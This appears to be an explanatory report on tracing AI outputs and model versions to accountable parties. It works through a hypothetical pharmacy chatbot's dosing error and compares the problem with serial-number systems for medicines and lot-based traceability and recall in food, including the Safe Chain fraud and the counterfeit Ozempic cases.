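# Tracing AI outputs and model versions back to accountable parties

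## What it means to trace an AI output to an accountable party

Tracing an AI output means working back from something an AI system produced (a text, an image, a recommendation, or an action such as sending a message) to the system and then to an accountable party. An accountable party is an identifiable person or organisation that others can require to explain, repair or pay. Injured people, regulators, courts and insurers all want this, but few AI products come from a single company. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) started with 36 suppliers of large general-purpose models and used an automated search to gather more than 13,000 public documents, dating from November 2022 to October 2026. It found about 9,700 organisations tied to one another, for example by supplying models, data, chips or money. About 4,500 remained after it dropped those that hardly appear.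 The map misses private deals that leave no public document. Cen and colleagues observe that responsibility fragments when many organisations build and run AI systems jointly.

### A pharmacy's chatbot

In a hypothetical case, a customer asks the chatbot on a pharmacy's website how much of a liquid medicine to take. The correct dose is 2.5 millilitres, but the chatbot answers 25. She takes that much and ends up in hospital. Her only record of the exchange is a screenshot with the pharmacy's logo.

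The pharmacy bought the chatbot from a software firm. The firm took an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its weights (the numbers set in training and used to compute each output), and trained it further on questions about medicines. The modified model runs on a cloud company's servers. When too many people write at once, the software firm sends the overflow to a company the pharmacy's staff have never heard of, which runs its own model on its own servers.

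Five organisations were involved in producing the wrong number. The pharmacy is the deployer, the organisation that puts the AI system to use. The laboratory that released the open-weight model and the software firm that modified it are both developers. The cloud company is a host, meaning that the model runs on its servers, and the overflow company is both a developer and a host. The AI system includes the models, the standing instructions that the software firm wrote for the chatbot, the filters, any tools, and the software that passes messages back and forth.

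People use these words differently, which can cause trouble in an investigation. The EU's AI Act uses "provider" for a developer that puts a model or system on the market. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls an organisation in the pharmacy's position the "user" and keeps "deployer" for the firm in the middle that adapts the model. Two documents about the same overdose could therefore name different companies as the deployer and both be right by their own definitions.

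Each party also knows something the others do not. According to Reed and colleagues, developers usually know the weaknesses of their models but not how others will use them. The firms that adapt models to the setting where the harm occurs are often smaller and less expert. The business that finally uses the model understands that use best, but may not know about failures the developer found long before.

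### The four links

To get from the screenshot to someone who must answer for it, an investigator has to establish four things:

1. **Output to system.** The text really came from the pharmacy's chatbot, and from one of its two models rather than the other.
2. **System to version.** The system was in a particular state at that moment, counting the weights, the standing instructions and every other component that can change an answer.
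3. **Version or session to deployer or account.** That version, in that conversation, was running for this pharmacy, under an account that some company's records show.
4. **Account to legal person.** The account belongs to a person or organisation that exists in law and that a court or regulator can reach.

The case for building tracing systems is that if all four links hold, an investigator can attribute the harm, which makes accountability possible. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, treat accountability as an arrangement in which one party gives an account of its conduct to a forum, such as a regulator, which judges the account and may impose consequences. Tracing can identify the right party for the forum, but it can't make the forum act. Attribution still has to come first, because the arrangement fails if the wrong party is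 called to account.

The argument needs every link, because each starts from the one before. Suppose the software firm kept no record of which model answered on Saturday. The investigator guesses that it was the modified open-weight model, asks it the customer's question a thousand times, gets 2.5 millilitres every time, and closes the case. The overflow model, which wrote the answer, keeps taking questions at busy hours. The risk of this kind of mistake is common in systems that several firms run together. Cobbe and colleagues point out that the path data takes between companies can change from one use to the next, and may become fully apparent only once the outcome exists.

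Or suppose the investigator has the right model, but the software firm rewrote the standing instructions on Monday. When she tests the system on Wednesday, it is no longer the same system that did the harm on Saturday. *AI System Documentation* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes a response to the agency's request for public comment on AI accountability in which one commenter wanted deployers to record what they had deployed and what had changed between development and deployment. Without such a record, a clean test result on Wednesday is no evidence of how the system behaved on Saturday.

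The link from session to account can break even when everyone keeps logs. The overflow company's records show a request from the software firm, which holds the account, but may not show which of the firm's clients the request was for. Only the software firm can identify the client, and if it has deleted its records or gone out of business, the overflow company's records lead only to the software firm.

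An account held by a licensed pharmacy is easy to trace to a legal person. If the account instead belongs to a website that sells pills without a licence and pays by prepaid card, the first three links might hold and still lead the investigator only to an e-mail address. In 2023 Cobbe and colleagues wrote that companies selling AI as an online service typically made few checks, if any, on who their customers were or what they intended. Some may check more now, but the example still applies if even one does not.

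A chain of links also fails more often than any single link in it. If each of the four links held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The 90% figure is only an illustration, and real failures probably cluster, since a firm that keeps bad records of its versions is likely to keep bad records of its accounts too. Clustering would raise the joint figure somewhat, but not above that of the weakest link.

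The customer doesn't need a chain of evidence to know whom to complain to, because the pharmacy's logo is on the screenshot. For many incidents, the brand on the screen may well be the shortest route to compensation. But the pharmacy is the party least able to say where the 25 came from. It can apologise and perhaps pay, but it cannot repair a model it has never seen or warn the software firm's other clients. Reed and colleagues add that putting the whole burden on one party is unfair, because it makes that party liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. Many harmful outputs, such as fraudulent messages, also have no logo or a stolen one.

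### Tracing back, tracking forward and recall

The four links run in one direction, from the harmful output to its source. Food regulators, who have thought about this for longer, define traceability to cover both directions. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, the international body for food standards, calls it the ability "to follow the movement of a food" through given stages of production, processing and distribution, as quoted on the *Traceability & recalls* page of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). Tracing back means going from a bad item to where it came from, while tracking forward means going from a source to everyone who received something from it. Codex defines recall separately, as removing food from the market at any stage, including food consumers already have at home.

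In the pharmacy case, the investigator traces the output back to a version. The software firm then has to find the other pharmacies that ran that version and the other customers who asked about doses. Only then can anyone withdraw it and warn people. Completing one step does not guarantee that the next will succeed. A firm might identify the faulty version within an hour and still not know who else received its answers.

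Recalling an AI model can be easier or harder than recalling food. The software firm can switch off a hosted version for all its clients at once, which no food company can do with jars in kitchens. But if the fault lies in the open-weight model, the laboratory that released it cannot delete the copies on other people's computers and may not know who has them.

Tracing forward or backward does not require any one firm to see the whole chain. Under the *Global Traceability Standard* from GS1 (2017), the organisation behind the standard product barcode, every firm should at least be able to name its direct suppliers and direct recipients. An investigator can then go from firm to firm, asking each for the next name. This suits supply chains because a firm often does not know its suppliers' suppliers, and may regard the names of its own suppliers as a commercial secret. Cobbe and colleagues describe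 the same limit among firms that supply AI, which may understand the chain only one or two steps away from themselves. The pharmacy that did not know about the overflow company is an ordinary case. The method's weakness is that a single firm that cannot or will not name the next one stops the whole inquiry.

### Source, cause and liability

Suppose the tracing works. The records show that a known version of the overflow model wrote the answer for this pharmacy, under the software firm's account, and both companies are easy to find. We still don't know why the answer was 25. The overflow company's training data may have contained a misprinted dose table. The software firm may have told the model to keep its answers short, so that it dropped a step in a calculation. The pharmacy may have uploaded a leaflet with the decimal point missing. Or the leaflet may have been correct, and the software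 firm's own model may have read it properly, but the overflow model never received it. The records would be the same in all four cases, although the party at fault would differ.

Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, includes this further requirement in his definition of traceability. His *Outlining Traceability* (2021) treats it as a principle for putting accountability into practice in computing. Traceability requires establishing how a system worked and also "how it was created and for what purpose", in a way that explains why the system behaves as it does. Records of how the system was built and operated must connect to the human decisions behind them. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that one should be able to reconstruct which components, settings and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given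 time, and link the result to responsible parties.

Kroll's traceability is thus much broader than the Codex kind, which follows an object's movement and leaves the explanation to others. The four links are closer to Codex. They identify where an output came from, so attributing harm in the argument above can only mean attributing it to a source. Knowing the source is still useful. In food, according to CAST's *Food Traceability*, a 2023 paper from the US Council for Agricultural Science and Technology, finding the affected product sooner lets investigators start looking for the root cause while the search can still yield useful information. Likewise, an investigator needs to know which model version answered on Saturday before they can examine it.

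Accountability can be unclear even when the cause of a failure is known. Kroll's *Accountability in Computer Systems* (2020) opens with the first Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself shortly after launch in June 1996, at a direct loss of about $370 million. The software tried to store a number in a format too small to hold it, and because the active and backup computers were running the same calculation, both crashed. The inquiry board reconstructed the failure in detail, but it spread responsibility over programmers, designers, requirements engineers, testers and project managers, and no individual or team answered for the loss. This is usually called the problem of many hands, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied to computing in the 1990s. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) extends her analysis to machine learning, where outside toolkits and other people's models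 can make the number of contributors almost indefinite. Kroll does not regard Ariane as a plain failure of accountability, though, because the European Space Agency answered as an organisation and engineering practice changed. The accountable party need not be the person who wrote the faulty code, and in this case it was the agency.

Kroll separates three grounds for holding someone responsible: they caused the outcome, they were at fault, or they had a duty. In the pharmacy case, a different organisation could be responsible on each ground. The company behind the overflow model may have caused the outcome, because its model produced the number. The software firm may be at fault for routing medical questions to a model it had never tested on them. The pharmacy may have a duty to its customer whatever the other two did.

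Liability, by contrast, concerns what is owed to the person harmed, and a court can settle it without anyone having explained what went wrong. The space agency was clearly liable for the cost of Ariane even though the lines of accountability inside the project remained unclear. Conversely, Kroll notes that software sellers often disclaim liability in their contracts, so a business may depend on a program it does not control and have no claim against the firm that made it. Even when an investigator knows the source, which party is liable depends on legal duties that no tracing record can settle.

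### Why medicines and food

Medicines and food are a useful comparison because a product in either trade can pass through many firms before it harms someone who dealt only with the last one. GS1 distinguishes between identifying a kind of product, a batch or lot (such as items made at the same time), and a single item. Many medicine packs carry their own serial numbers, while food firms mostly keep records by the lot. An investigator of the overdose needs something like both. She has to find the one message shown in the screenshot among all the others, and she has to identify the model version, which is like a lot because a fault in it may affect every answer it gives. GS1's standard already includes digital objects among the things a firm might trace, but an identifier is harder to keep with a chatbot's answer than with a carton, because a customer who copies out the answer for a friend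 copies only the words.

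## Serial numbers on medicine packs: how they work and how they fail

The EU and the United States both require a serial number on each pack of most prescription medicines, mainly to keep falsified medicines from reaching patients. In the EU, a pharmacist checks that the number is genuine and unused. In the United States, each firm that sells a pack passes on a record of the sale, so an investigator can trace the pack from the pharmacy back to the manufacturer.

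EU law counts any medicine as "falsified" if it carries false information about its identity, source or history, as the European Commission explains in *Trends in the falsification of medicinal products* (2024). A bottle can contain the right drug and still be falsified if someone has forged the record of where it came from.

### The two designs

The EU system rests on the Falsified Medicines Directive of 2011 and has operated since 9 February 2019. A pack goes through it in four steps:

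1. The manufacturer prints a square barcode on the pack, containing the serial number, product code, batch number and expiry date. It also seals the pack so that opening it leaves a visible trace.
2. The manufacturer uploads the number to a European hub, which passes it on to national databases.
3. A pharmacist scans the barcode before handing over the pack, and the database shows whether the number exists and is still active.
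4. The pharmacist retires the number (the official term is "decommissioning"), so that later checks of it fail.

Trying to retire the same number again sets off an alarm, according to *securPharm* (2026), a summary by ABDA, the federation of German pharmacists' associations. The system covers about 10 billion packs a year and some 124,000 pharmacies in 31 countries. Mjaanes, the general manager of EMVO, the non-profit body that runs the hub, gives these figures in the presentation *European Medicines Verification Organisation* (2025).

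Wholesalers check much less because the rules, to spare them work, let them skip packs that come from the manufacturer, the company licensed to sell the medicine or a wholesaler designated for the purpose. The database also doesn't show where a pack is. Manufacturers would like it to track packs along their route, and so would some national authorities, which hope this would help them manage shortages. For now, an investigator who finds a fake learns that its number is bad, but has to reconstruct its route largely from the paperwork of the firms that handled it.

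The American design starts from those papers. Under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013, a manufacturer that sells a pack to a wholesaler hands over a transaction record naming the product, seller, buyer and date. The wholesaler does the same when it sells to a pharmacy. Each firm may deal only with authorised trading partners, meaning firms with the licence or registration the Act requires, and must keep its records for at least six years. Someone with a suspect bottle can therefore trace it back one firm at a time, as under GS1's standard. Since 27 November 2023 the Act has required firms to exchange this data electronically, according to *A Refill on Relief*, a briefing by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. But American pharmacies don't retire a pack's serial number when they dispense the pack, and there is no central database for doing so.

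### False paperwork

Transaction records are reliable only if the firms that write them are honest. The brothers Patrick and Charles Boyd founded Safe Chain Solutions, a medicines wholesaler in Maryland. Between April 2020 and September 2021, they bought more than 28,000 bottles of HIV drugs from at least five black-market suppliers and resold them to pharmacies. The $92.8 million usually cited in the case is what the Boyds paid for the drugs, so the pharmacies paid more.

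*Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Convicted*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Florida, summarises one supplier's testimony that he bought the drugs from patients on the street, removed the prescription labels and shipped the bottles in cardboard boxes, some of them taken from the trash. The Boyds then sold the drugs with false paperwork naming legitimate distributors as the source, and some of that paperwork came after the sale. *Counterfeit drug crimes typically earn light sentences* (2026), from the Partnership for Safe Medicines, which campaigns against counterfeit drugs, cites an August 2020 e-mail in which Charles Boyd corrected a consultant. The consultant's job was to supply the Act's required transaction records for medicines Safe Chain had already sold.

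The first warnings came from pharmacies that inspected the bottles. From August 2020, they told Safe Chain that bottles were dirty, had been tampered with, or held the wrong drug. One patient swallowed Seroquel, an antipsychotic, instead of his HIV medicine and was unconscious for 24 hours. The company's director of compliance objected repeatedly, but the Boyds ignored her and failed to report many of the incidents to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator. In July 2021 Gilead Sciences, which makes several of the drugs, obtained an injunction against Safe Chain and raided its warehouse. The Wall Street Journal published the story in January 2022, and prosecutors brought an indictment in June 2024, almost four years after the first complaints. The Partnership for Safe Medicines argues that the FDA should have stepped in much earlier.

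A jury convicted both brothers on 29 October 2025. In March 2026 a judge sentenced Charles Boyd to 20 years in prison and Patrick Boyd to 18, according to the same office's *Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Sentenced*. Adam Brosius, a co-owner who had pleaded guilty, received 97 months. One of the convictions was for conspiring to traffic in medical products with false documentation, so the false records helped the prosecution. A duty to keep records can make a fraud easier to punish even when it has done little to prevent the fraud.

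The scheme ended before the electronic requirements took effect, and those requirements would probably make it harder to repeat. But checking the serial number alone might not have exposed the Boyds. Many of their bottles were originally genuine, so the manufacturer would have recognised any original code still on them. The EU's retirement step is better suited to this kind of fraud. The pharmacist who first dispensed a bottle would have retired its number, so a second pharmacist's scan of the same bottle would have failed.

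### Copied numbers

Forgers can copy serial numbers from genuine packs. In October 2023 the EU's medicines agency, EMA (2023), announced that fake pens of the diabetes drug Ozempic had turned up at wholesalers in the EU and the UK. The packs carried batch numbers, barcodes and serial numbers from genuine packs. But when they were scanned, the database showed the serial numbers as inactive, presumably because pharmacies had already dispensed the genuine packs.

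So scanning caught a perfect copy of the code, but late. According to The Independent, an Austrian wholesaler had sold the pens to Germany, and from there they went to two British wholesalers. PTA IN LOVE's *Ozempic-Fälschung*, from a German magazine for pharmacy assistants, reports that 199 packs came from Austria. The Austrian and German regulators formally cited the wholesalers in their countries for not following required procedures, including security measures. The British firms had fewer ways to check the packs, because the EU rules had stopped applying to the UK in January 2021, as TraceLink's *European Union Regulatory Updates* notes. The British regulator, MHRA (2023), said it had accounted for all the pens and that none had reached British patients.

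Once a pharmacist dispenses a pack and retires its number, a fake carrying the same number fails the scan. But if a forger copies the number from a pack still in a warehouse, the fake can reach a pharmacy first. The scan then succeeds, the pharmacist retires the number, and the patient goes home with the fake. The genuine pack sets off an alarm when someone scans it, perhaps weeks later, which reveals that a copy exists but comes too late to protect the patient.

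In other cases nobody scanned the pack at all. BASG's *Warning of counterfeit Ozempic®* (2023), from the Austrian regulator, reported that several patients had needed hospital treatment after using suspected fakes, and described a serious reaction with low blood sugar and a seizure. The police investigation indicated that the pens came from a physician, who had probably obtained them from somewhere other than a pharmacy. The regulator found no sign that legal pharmacies in Austria had supplied any. The manufacturer, Novo Nordisk (2023), told health professionals in a letter that most of the fakes reported worldwide had not come through authorised pharmacies, but that a few had, including in the EU.

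In the United States, fakes got further into the legal trade. By 21 December 2023 the FDA (2025) had seized thousands of units of counterfeit Ozempic from the legal supply chain, and its warning listed just one lot number and one serial number. If all those units carried that serial number, as the warning suggests, any system that retired each serial number after use would have flagged the second pack. That year a customer at an American retail pharmacy bought a fake that reportedly contained a form of insulin, according to *Counterfeit Ozempic Found in US Retail Pharmacy* from NABP, the association of American pharmacy boards.

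Several hundred later fakes, which the FDA seized in April 2025, had a real lot number but invented serial numbers, Novo Nordisk told Michigan Public in *The FDA warns patients about counterfeit Ozempic that may be in circulation* (2025). Anyone who checked only the lot number would have accepted them. Forgers can easily reuse a lot number because thousands of genuine packs share it, so a repeated lot number isn't evidence of forgery. Wingrove's 2024 Reuters investigation, *How fake Ozempic batch numbers help criminal groups spread dangerous drugs*, found fakes in at least ten countries with the same batch number, which was meant for Egypt. When more fakes with a genuine lot number appeared in December 2025, the FDA told people to check the position of the letters "EXP/LOT" on the pen's label.

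### False alarms

The EU system raises an alert whenever an attempt to check or retire a serial number fails, and in its first year it raised far too many. GMP Publishing's *FMD alerts in 2020* reports that alerts initially occurred in about 6% of all scans. Brennan (2019) reported in *40% of Manufacturers Fail to Connect to EU Medicines Verification System* that EMVO was working with a false-alert rate of 3% in July 2019. Some manufacturers had put packs on the market without uploading the serial numbers, so the database treated genuine packs as unknown. Other alerts came from out-of-date software or misconfigured scanners in pharmacies. For the German part of the system, *Drug Data and Databases* also lists caps lock being switched on as a cause.

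By December 2025 the alert rate was 0.08%, according to Queirós's *EMVO and EMVS Update*. That is nearly forty times lower than 3%, but EMVO changed its method of calculation in 2021, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. EMVO's target is 0.05%.

How many alarms 0.08% comes to depends on what it is a share of. The 6% was a share of scans, and every alert comes from a scan, so the natural reading is a share of transactions, though EMVO's presentation doesn't define the rate. Queirós gives a total of about 14 billion transactions a year, which would mean:

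14,000,000,000 × 0.0008 = 11,200,000 alerts a year

or about 31,000 a day. If the rate is a share of the 10 billion packs instead, the total is 8 million, and the argument below hardly changes.

Confirmed fakes are very rare by comparison. The European Commission's 2024 report counts 11 cases since 2019, or roughly two a year. This figure understates the number of fakes because it covers only medicines with a single EU-wide authorisation, leaves out fakes that nobody noticed, and counts cases that can each involve many packs. But even if there were a hundred times as many cases, each involving 200 packs (about as many as in the German Ozempic case), and every pack triggered an alert, fakes would cause about 44,000 alerts a year. That would be only about 1 in 250 of all alerts.

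The cause is the base rate, meaning how common fakes are. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a pack is fake after an alert equals the probability beforehand, multiplied by the chance that a fake triggers an alert and divided by the overall alert rate. If every fake triggers an alert and the overall alert rate is 0.0008, an alert makes a fake 1,250 times more likely (1 ÷ 0.0008). That is strong evidence, but if only one pack in ten million is fake, a pack that triggers an alert still has only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being fake. The same calculation applies when people scan large numbers of texts for watermarks.

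An alarm system can work even when most of its alarms are false, if someone has time to investigate each one. ABDA counts 50 million transactions a week in Germany and about 16,600 public pharmacies. Ignoring the fact that wholesalers and hospitals do some of the scanning, an alert rate of 0.08% would give each pharmacy two or three alerts a week, while a rate of 3% would give it about ninety. A pharmacist can investigate two or three packs with some care, but if she got ninety alerts a week she would soon learn to ignore them.

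In principle, a pharmacist who suspects that a pack is falsified must not dispense it. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Safety features* counts an alert as grounds for suspicion once someone has ruled out a technical or procedural error. But in 2019 EMVO's members proposed that pharmacists keep dispensing packs that triggered false alerts until the rate settled below 0.05%, because patients would otherwise go without their medicines. In March 2024 six member states still allowed pharmacists to dispense packs that raised alerts. Some pharmacists told the Commission's consultants that they had stopped retiring serial numbers because the alerts delayed their work and annoyed patients.

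Failing to retire a pack's number also makes copying easier. In September 2023, pharmacists and hospitals failed to retire 26% of the packs they dispensed. By December 2025 they were retiring about 90%, but with 10 billion packs a year, the remaining tenth is roughly a billion. The numbers on those packs stay active, and a forger who finds an empty box in a bin can copy its number onto a fake that will pass its first scan.

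### Gaps and delay

The American system does not yet fully cover small pharmacies. Congress passed the Drug Supply Chain Security Act in 2013 and gave the industry ten years to prepare for electronic tracing of each pack. Many firms were not ready by the November 2023 deadline, and the FDA gave them more time. On 6 August 2026 it extended the exemption for small pharmacies for another year, to 27 November 2027. The FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* covers any pharmacy whose owner has 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and qualified technicians and, where relevant, the firms that trade with it.

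The FDA exempts small pharmacies because it hasn't finished assessing whether they can obtain, afford and run the necessary equipment. They must still buy from authorised partners, and the packs must still carry their identifiers. In April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to Pure Indulgence Aesthetics, a business that could not show it had met those duties. But a pharmacy can rely on the exemption without telling the FDA, so an investigator may find out only on arrival that the electronic records stop one step short of the patient.

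Europe also had delays. In July 2019, five months after its system started, 40% of manufacturers had not connected to it. Greece joined only in 2025 and Italy was due to follow in 2026, because both had older national systems and the law gave them extra years.

After the system had run for five years, the Commission had to report to the European Parliament on whether it had worked, and concluded in 2024 that it could not yet tell. It gave five reasons: many pharmacies had not connected, some that had were not using the system effectively, several national systems still produced too many false alerts, the organisations in charge disagreed about how to use the data, and member states had no common procedure for confirming a fake and no central file of cases. The report's own figures weaken the first reason, since only six pharmacies were unconnected in March 2024, against more than 116,000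 connected ones. More than a tenth of hospitals and similar institutions were still unconnected.

The last reason matters most, and more scanning would not fix it. Before the system began, neither the EMA nor the national authorities had consistently counted falsified medicines, so the Commission had nothing to compare the later figures with. The EMA's figure for 2011 to 2016 is 30 potential cases, which can't be compared with 11 confirmed ones. All the national authorities that answered the survey believed that their region's supply chain had already been safe. A small number of fakes in legal pharmacies might mean that the system deters forgers, that there were few forgers to deter, or that fakes are going undetected. The Commission maintains that the rules make forgery harder and more expensive, which is plausible, but the evidence it collected isn't enough to tell which explanation is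 right.

### What a valid number proves

Checking a serial number authenticates the number but does not directly test what is in the pack. EDQM's *OMCL confirms falsification of Ozempic® batches*, from the Council of Europe's medicines-quality body, reports that laboratory tests of the fake Ozempic pens found a fast-acting insulin instead of semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic. PTA IN LOVE reported that German pharmacists had to open the boxes to look for fakes, because the pen was what revealed them. In the Safe Chain case, Charles Boyd texted his brother in August 2020 that a patient had opened a "sealed" bottle and found a different medicine, according to Weaver (2026) in the Miami Herald. A genuine label and serial number would have made that bottle more convincing.

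The pack connects the serial number to the medicine inside. Its seal is supposed to show that the pills are the ones the manufacturer put there. A pack can be in only one place at a time, so if the same number appears in two cities at once, one of the packs must be a copy. A pharmacist dispenses each pack only once and can retire its number then. If something goes wrong, a laboratory may have leftover pills or an injection pen to test.

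A chatbot's answer has none of these properties. Thousands of people can hold identical, genuine copies of it, so seeing its identifier twice is no sign of forgery, and there is no last use after which to retire the identifier. Nothing seals the identifier to the text, so anyone can move it to a different text unless it depends on the original text's content. Transaction records carry over more easily, since a company can record whose request it passed on, and to whom, without any object changing hands, but they are also the part of the medicine system that Safe Chain forged.

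## Batch records and recalls in food: how they work and how they fail

American food rules, like those for medicines, rely on each firm's own records, but they don't require a serial number on each item. Since 2005 most firms that process, pack, transport, store or sell food have had to record where each product came from, where it went and who carried it, a duty usually called "one step forward, one step back". Farms and restaurants are exempt, according to the Congressional Research Service report *The Food and Drug Administration's Food Traceability Rule* (2026).

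With such records, as under GS1's standard, investigators have to reconstruct a product's route firm by firm. In an example the Congressional Research Service adapts from the FDA, people have fallen ill after eating food from Restaurant A, Grocery Store B or Restaurant C, which have 15 direct and indirect suppliers between them. Restaurant C's records name Distributors E and F. Distributor E bought from Grower/Packer C, a farm that packs its own produce. Distributor F bought from Repacker B, which bought from Packer B, which bought from Grower D. Investigators trace the suppliers of Restaurant A and Grocery Store B in the same way, look for a supplier common to all three outlets, and find Grower/Packer C.

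Comparing routes like this can identify a supplier even when nobody recorded lots, but only if customers fell ill at several outlets. If only Restaurant C's customers had fallen ill, investigators could not have ruled out either grower from its records. The pharmacy case has the same problem, because there was only one overdose and either of two models could have written the answer.

### A test with 40 products

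The HHS Office of Inspector General, the US health department's internal watchdog, tried to trace 40 ordinary purchases for *Traceability in the Food Supply Chain* (2009). Its staff bought ten kinds of food, including eggs, flour, tomatoes and bottled water, in each of four metropolitan areas. They asked each shop where the product came from, asked the supplier the same question, and continued until they reached a farm or the border, or a firm gave no answer. A product counted as traced only if every firm could give information about that specific product or its lot, and no more than ten farms had contributed to the lot.

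Five of the 40 passed: three cartons of eggs, a container of yogurt and a bottle of water. The eggs were easy to trace because each carton had gone straight from a farm to a shop. For another 31 products, the staff could identify only the firms that had probably handled them. Most of those firms could estimate a range of deliveries that might have included the product. These estimates could include firms that had never handled it or miss some that had. For the other four products (a tomato, a bag of ice, a bottle of juice and a bottle of water), at least one firm gave no information about its possible sources.

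The main reason was that few firms kept lot information. The law required only manufacturers, processors and packers to record lot numbers, and only where such numbers existed. One ice maker complied without recording any, because it didn't divide its output into lots. Of the 44 distributors, wholesalers and storage firms that the watchdog interviewed, 30 kept no lot information, and none of the 21 retailers kept any.

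Many firms also fell short of the basic one-step duty. Of the 118 that had to keep records, 70 (59%) failed to provide everything the law required. The failures were less serious than that figure suggests, because a missing address or phone number counted as a failure and only six firms provided nothing. Firms were more likely to have incomplete details of their recipients (52%) than of their sources (20%), so the records were better suited to tracing back than to tracking forward. A quarter of the managers interviewed didn't know that the record-keeping rules existed.

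The HHS Office of Inspector General cautions that its results don't generalise to the whole food supply. Three shops never replied, and its staff bought replacement products elsewhere, so the sample may make the industry look slightly better than it is. The test is also old. Congress has since ordered a stricter system, but the FDA cannot yet enforce it.

### What the new US rule adds

Under a 2011 law, the FDA had to require better records for high-risk foods. The resulting rule, published in November 2022, covers foods such as leafy greens, cucumbers, eggs, nut butters and some cheeses and fish. It extends to farms and restaurants, except the smallest.

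Under the rule, firms assign a code to each lot, and the code is meant to stay with the food. FDA's *FSMA Final Rule on Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* lists the points at which firms must make a record: harvesting, cooling, initial packing, the first receipt of fish on land, shipping, receiving, and "transformation", which includes processing, mixing and repacking. The required data, such as dates, locations and quantities, varies from point to point. The firm that first packs a crop assigns the lot code. A distributor that only ships the boxes must pass the code on unchanged, while a firm that shreds or mixes the contents assigns a new code and links it to the old ones. If the crop comes from an exempt farm without a code, the firm that receives it must usually assign one.

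Firms also have to record the place that assigned the code. An investigator who finds the code and that location in a restaurant's records can go directly to the packer, without asking each distributor in between. At FDA's public meeting *Challenges and Solutions in Lot Level Food Traceability* (2026), the official who leads the agency's traceability work described this as a way to "jump more quickly" to where contamination could have occurred.

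When the FDA asks for records, a firm has 24 hours to produce them, unless the agency agrees to more time. During an outbreak, most firms must send them as a sortable spreadsheet. The older rule already set a 24-hour limit, but the new rule extends it to farms and restaurants and requires the records to include the lot code.

Going directly to the packer works only if every firm on the route has passed on the code. In *Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* (2025), the FDA argues that one firm's failure would break the chain of information even if most others were ready, so accurate data would not reach the shop or restaurant, where the agency generally has to start. For the same reason, the FDA rejected making different kinds of firm start complying at different times.

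In readiness exercises in spring 2026, the FDA asked 15 volunteer companies for records on a specific product, and most replied within 24 hours. But only 40% had the correct lot code at every point where they handled the food, and 27% had complete information about where the code came from, according to Food Safety Magazine's *FDA Traceability Rule Readiness Exercises Reveal Supply Chain Coordination Matters* (2026). Companies that volunteer are probably better prepared than most. The FDA (2026) found that coordination between trading partners mattered more than any particular technology, and some small firms did well with ordinary invoices and shipping papers. One obstacle was that large buyers each wanted the data in their own format.

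The rule was due to take effect on 20 January 2026. In March 2025 the FDA announced that it would give firms another 30 months, and in November 2025 Congress barred the agency from spending that year's funds on enforcing the rule before 20 July 2028. If enforcement starts then, it will come more than 17 years after the law that ordered the rule.

The FDA's central estimate is that the delay reduces benefits by about $91 million a year and saves firms about $54 million a year. The ranges are wide ($7 million to $260 million for the benefits, $3 million to $227 million for the savings), so the comparison is weak evidence that the delay is a mistake. Few firms expected to be ready by January 2026, so some of the lost benefits may not have occurred even without the delay.

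### How mixed lots widen a recall

Warehouses have the most trouble with lot codes. A pallet may arrive with several lots on it, and workers mix them further when they fill the slots they pick orders from. Some warehouses say they would have to scan every case to know which lot went where, and that this might cost too much. FDA's *Identifying Additional Flexibilities for Satisfying the Food Traceability Rule's Lot-Level Tracking Requirement* discusses two cheaper options. A warehouse could record a range of lots that might be in a shipment, or infer the likely lot from the order in which goods arrived and list other possible lots with it.

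Suppose a warehouse receives five lots of lettuce, numbered 1 to 5 in order of arrival, with 100 cases in each. It sends ten cases to each of 50 shops, and each shop's cases all come from one lot. Lot 3 then turns out to be contaminated. The size of the recall depends on what the warehouse recorded:

| Record for each shipment | Shops to contact | Cases to recall | Safe cases destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
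| The exact lot | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| The likely lot and its neighbours on either side | 30 | 300 | 200 |
| No lot | 50 | 500 | 400 |

With the middle option, the warehouse has to recall every shipment it listed as probably lot 2, 3 or 4, because each could be from lot 3.

Ranges hinder the search for the source less than they hinder the recall. If three shops have sick customers, and their records list lots 1 to 3, 2 to 4 and 3 to 5, investigators can identify lot 3 as the only one in all three records, but the warehouse still has to contact 30 shops. A House committee has told the FDA to run pilot projects to see whether investigators can trace food when restaurants, shops and warehouses don't record lot codes. The pilots could therefore succeed at finding sources and still leave recalls much broader than they need to be.

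The table covers the case where the lots stayed physically separate and only the records were vague. If a processor shreds all five lots together, every bag may contain some of the contaminated lettuce, and no record can make the recall smaller. In the 2009 test, 15 of the 37 firms that bought directly from farms mixed produce from more than ten farms, and almost half of those 15 mixed produce from 100 or more. For one bag of flour, the storage firm could only list every farm that had supplied wheat in the previous harvest season. A manager at a grain store estimated that contamination from one farm could put millions of bags of flour at risk.

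Whether the FDA should accept ranges and inferred codes is still in dispute. Supporters at the June 2026 meeting argued that these methods reflect how food actually moves and would cut costs while still providing useful information, but not everyone agreed, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The example suggests that the answer depends on how wide the ranges are. The FDA has raised the possibility of a limit of two or three lots, which would keep the recall within a known multiple of the smallest one possible. The same trade-off arises for AI. If the software firm in the pharmacy case records only that "the chatbot" answered, and not which version, every answer since the chatbot's launch is suspect.

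### Blaming the wrong food

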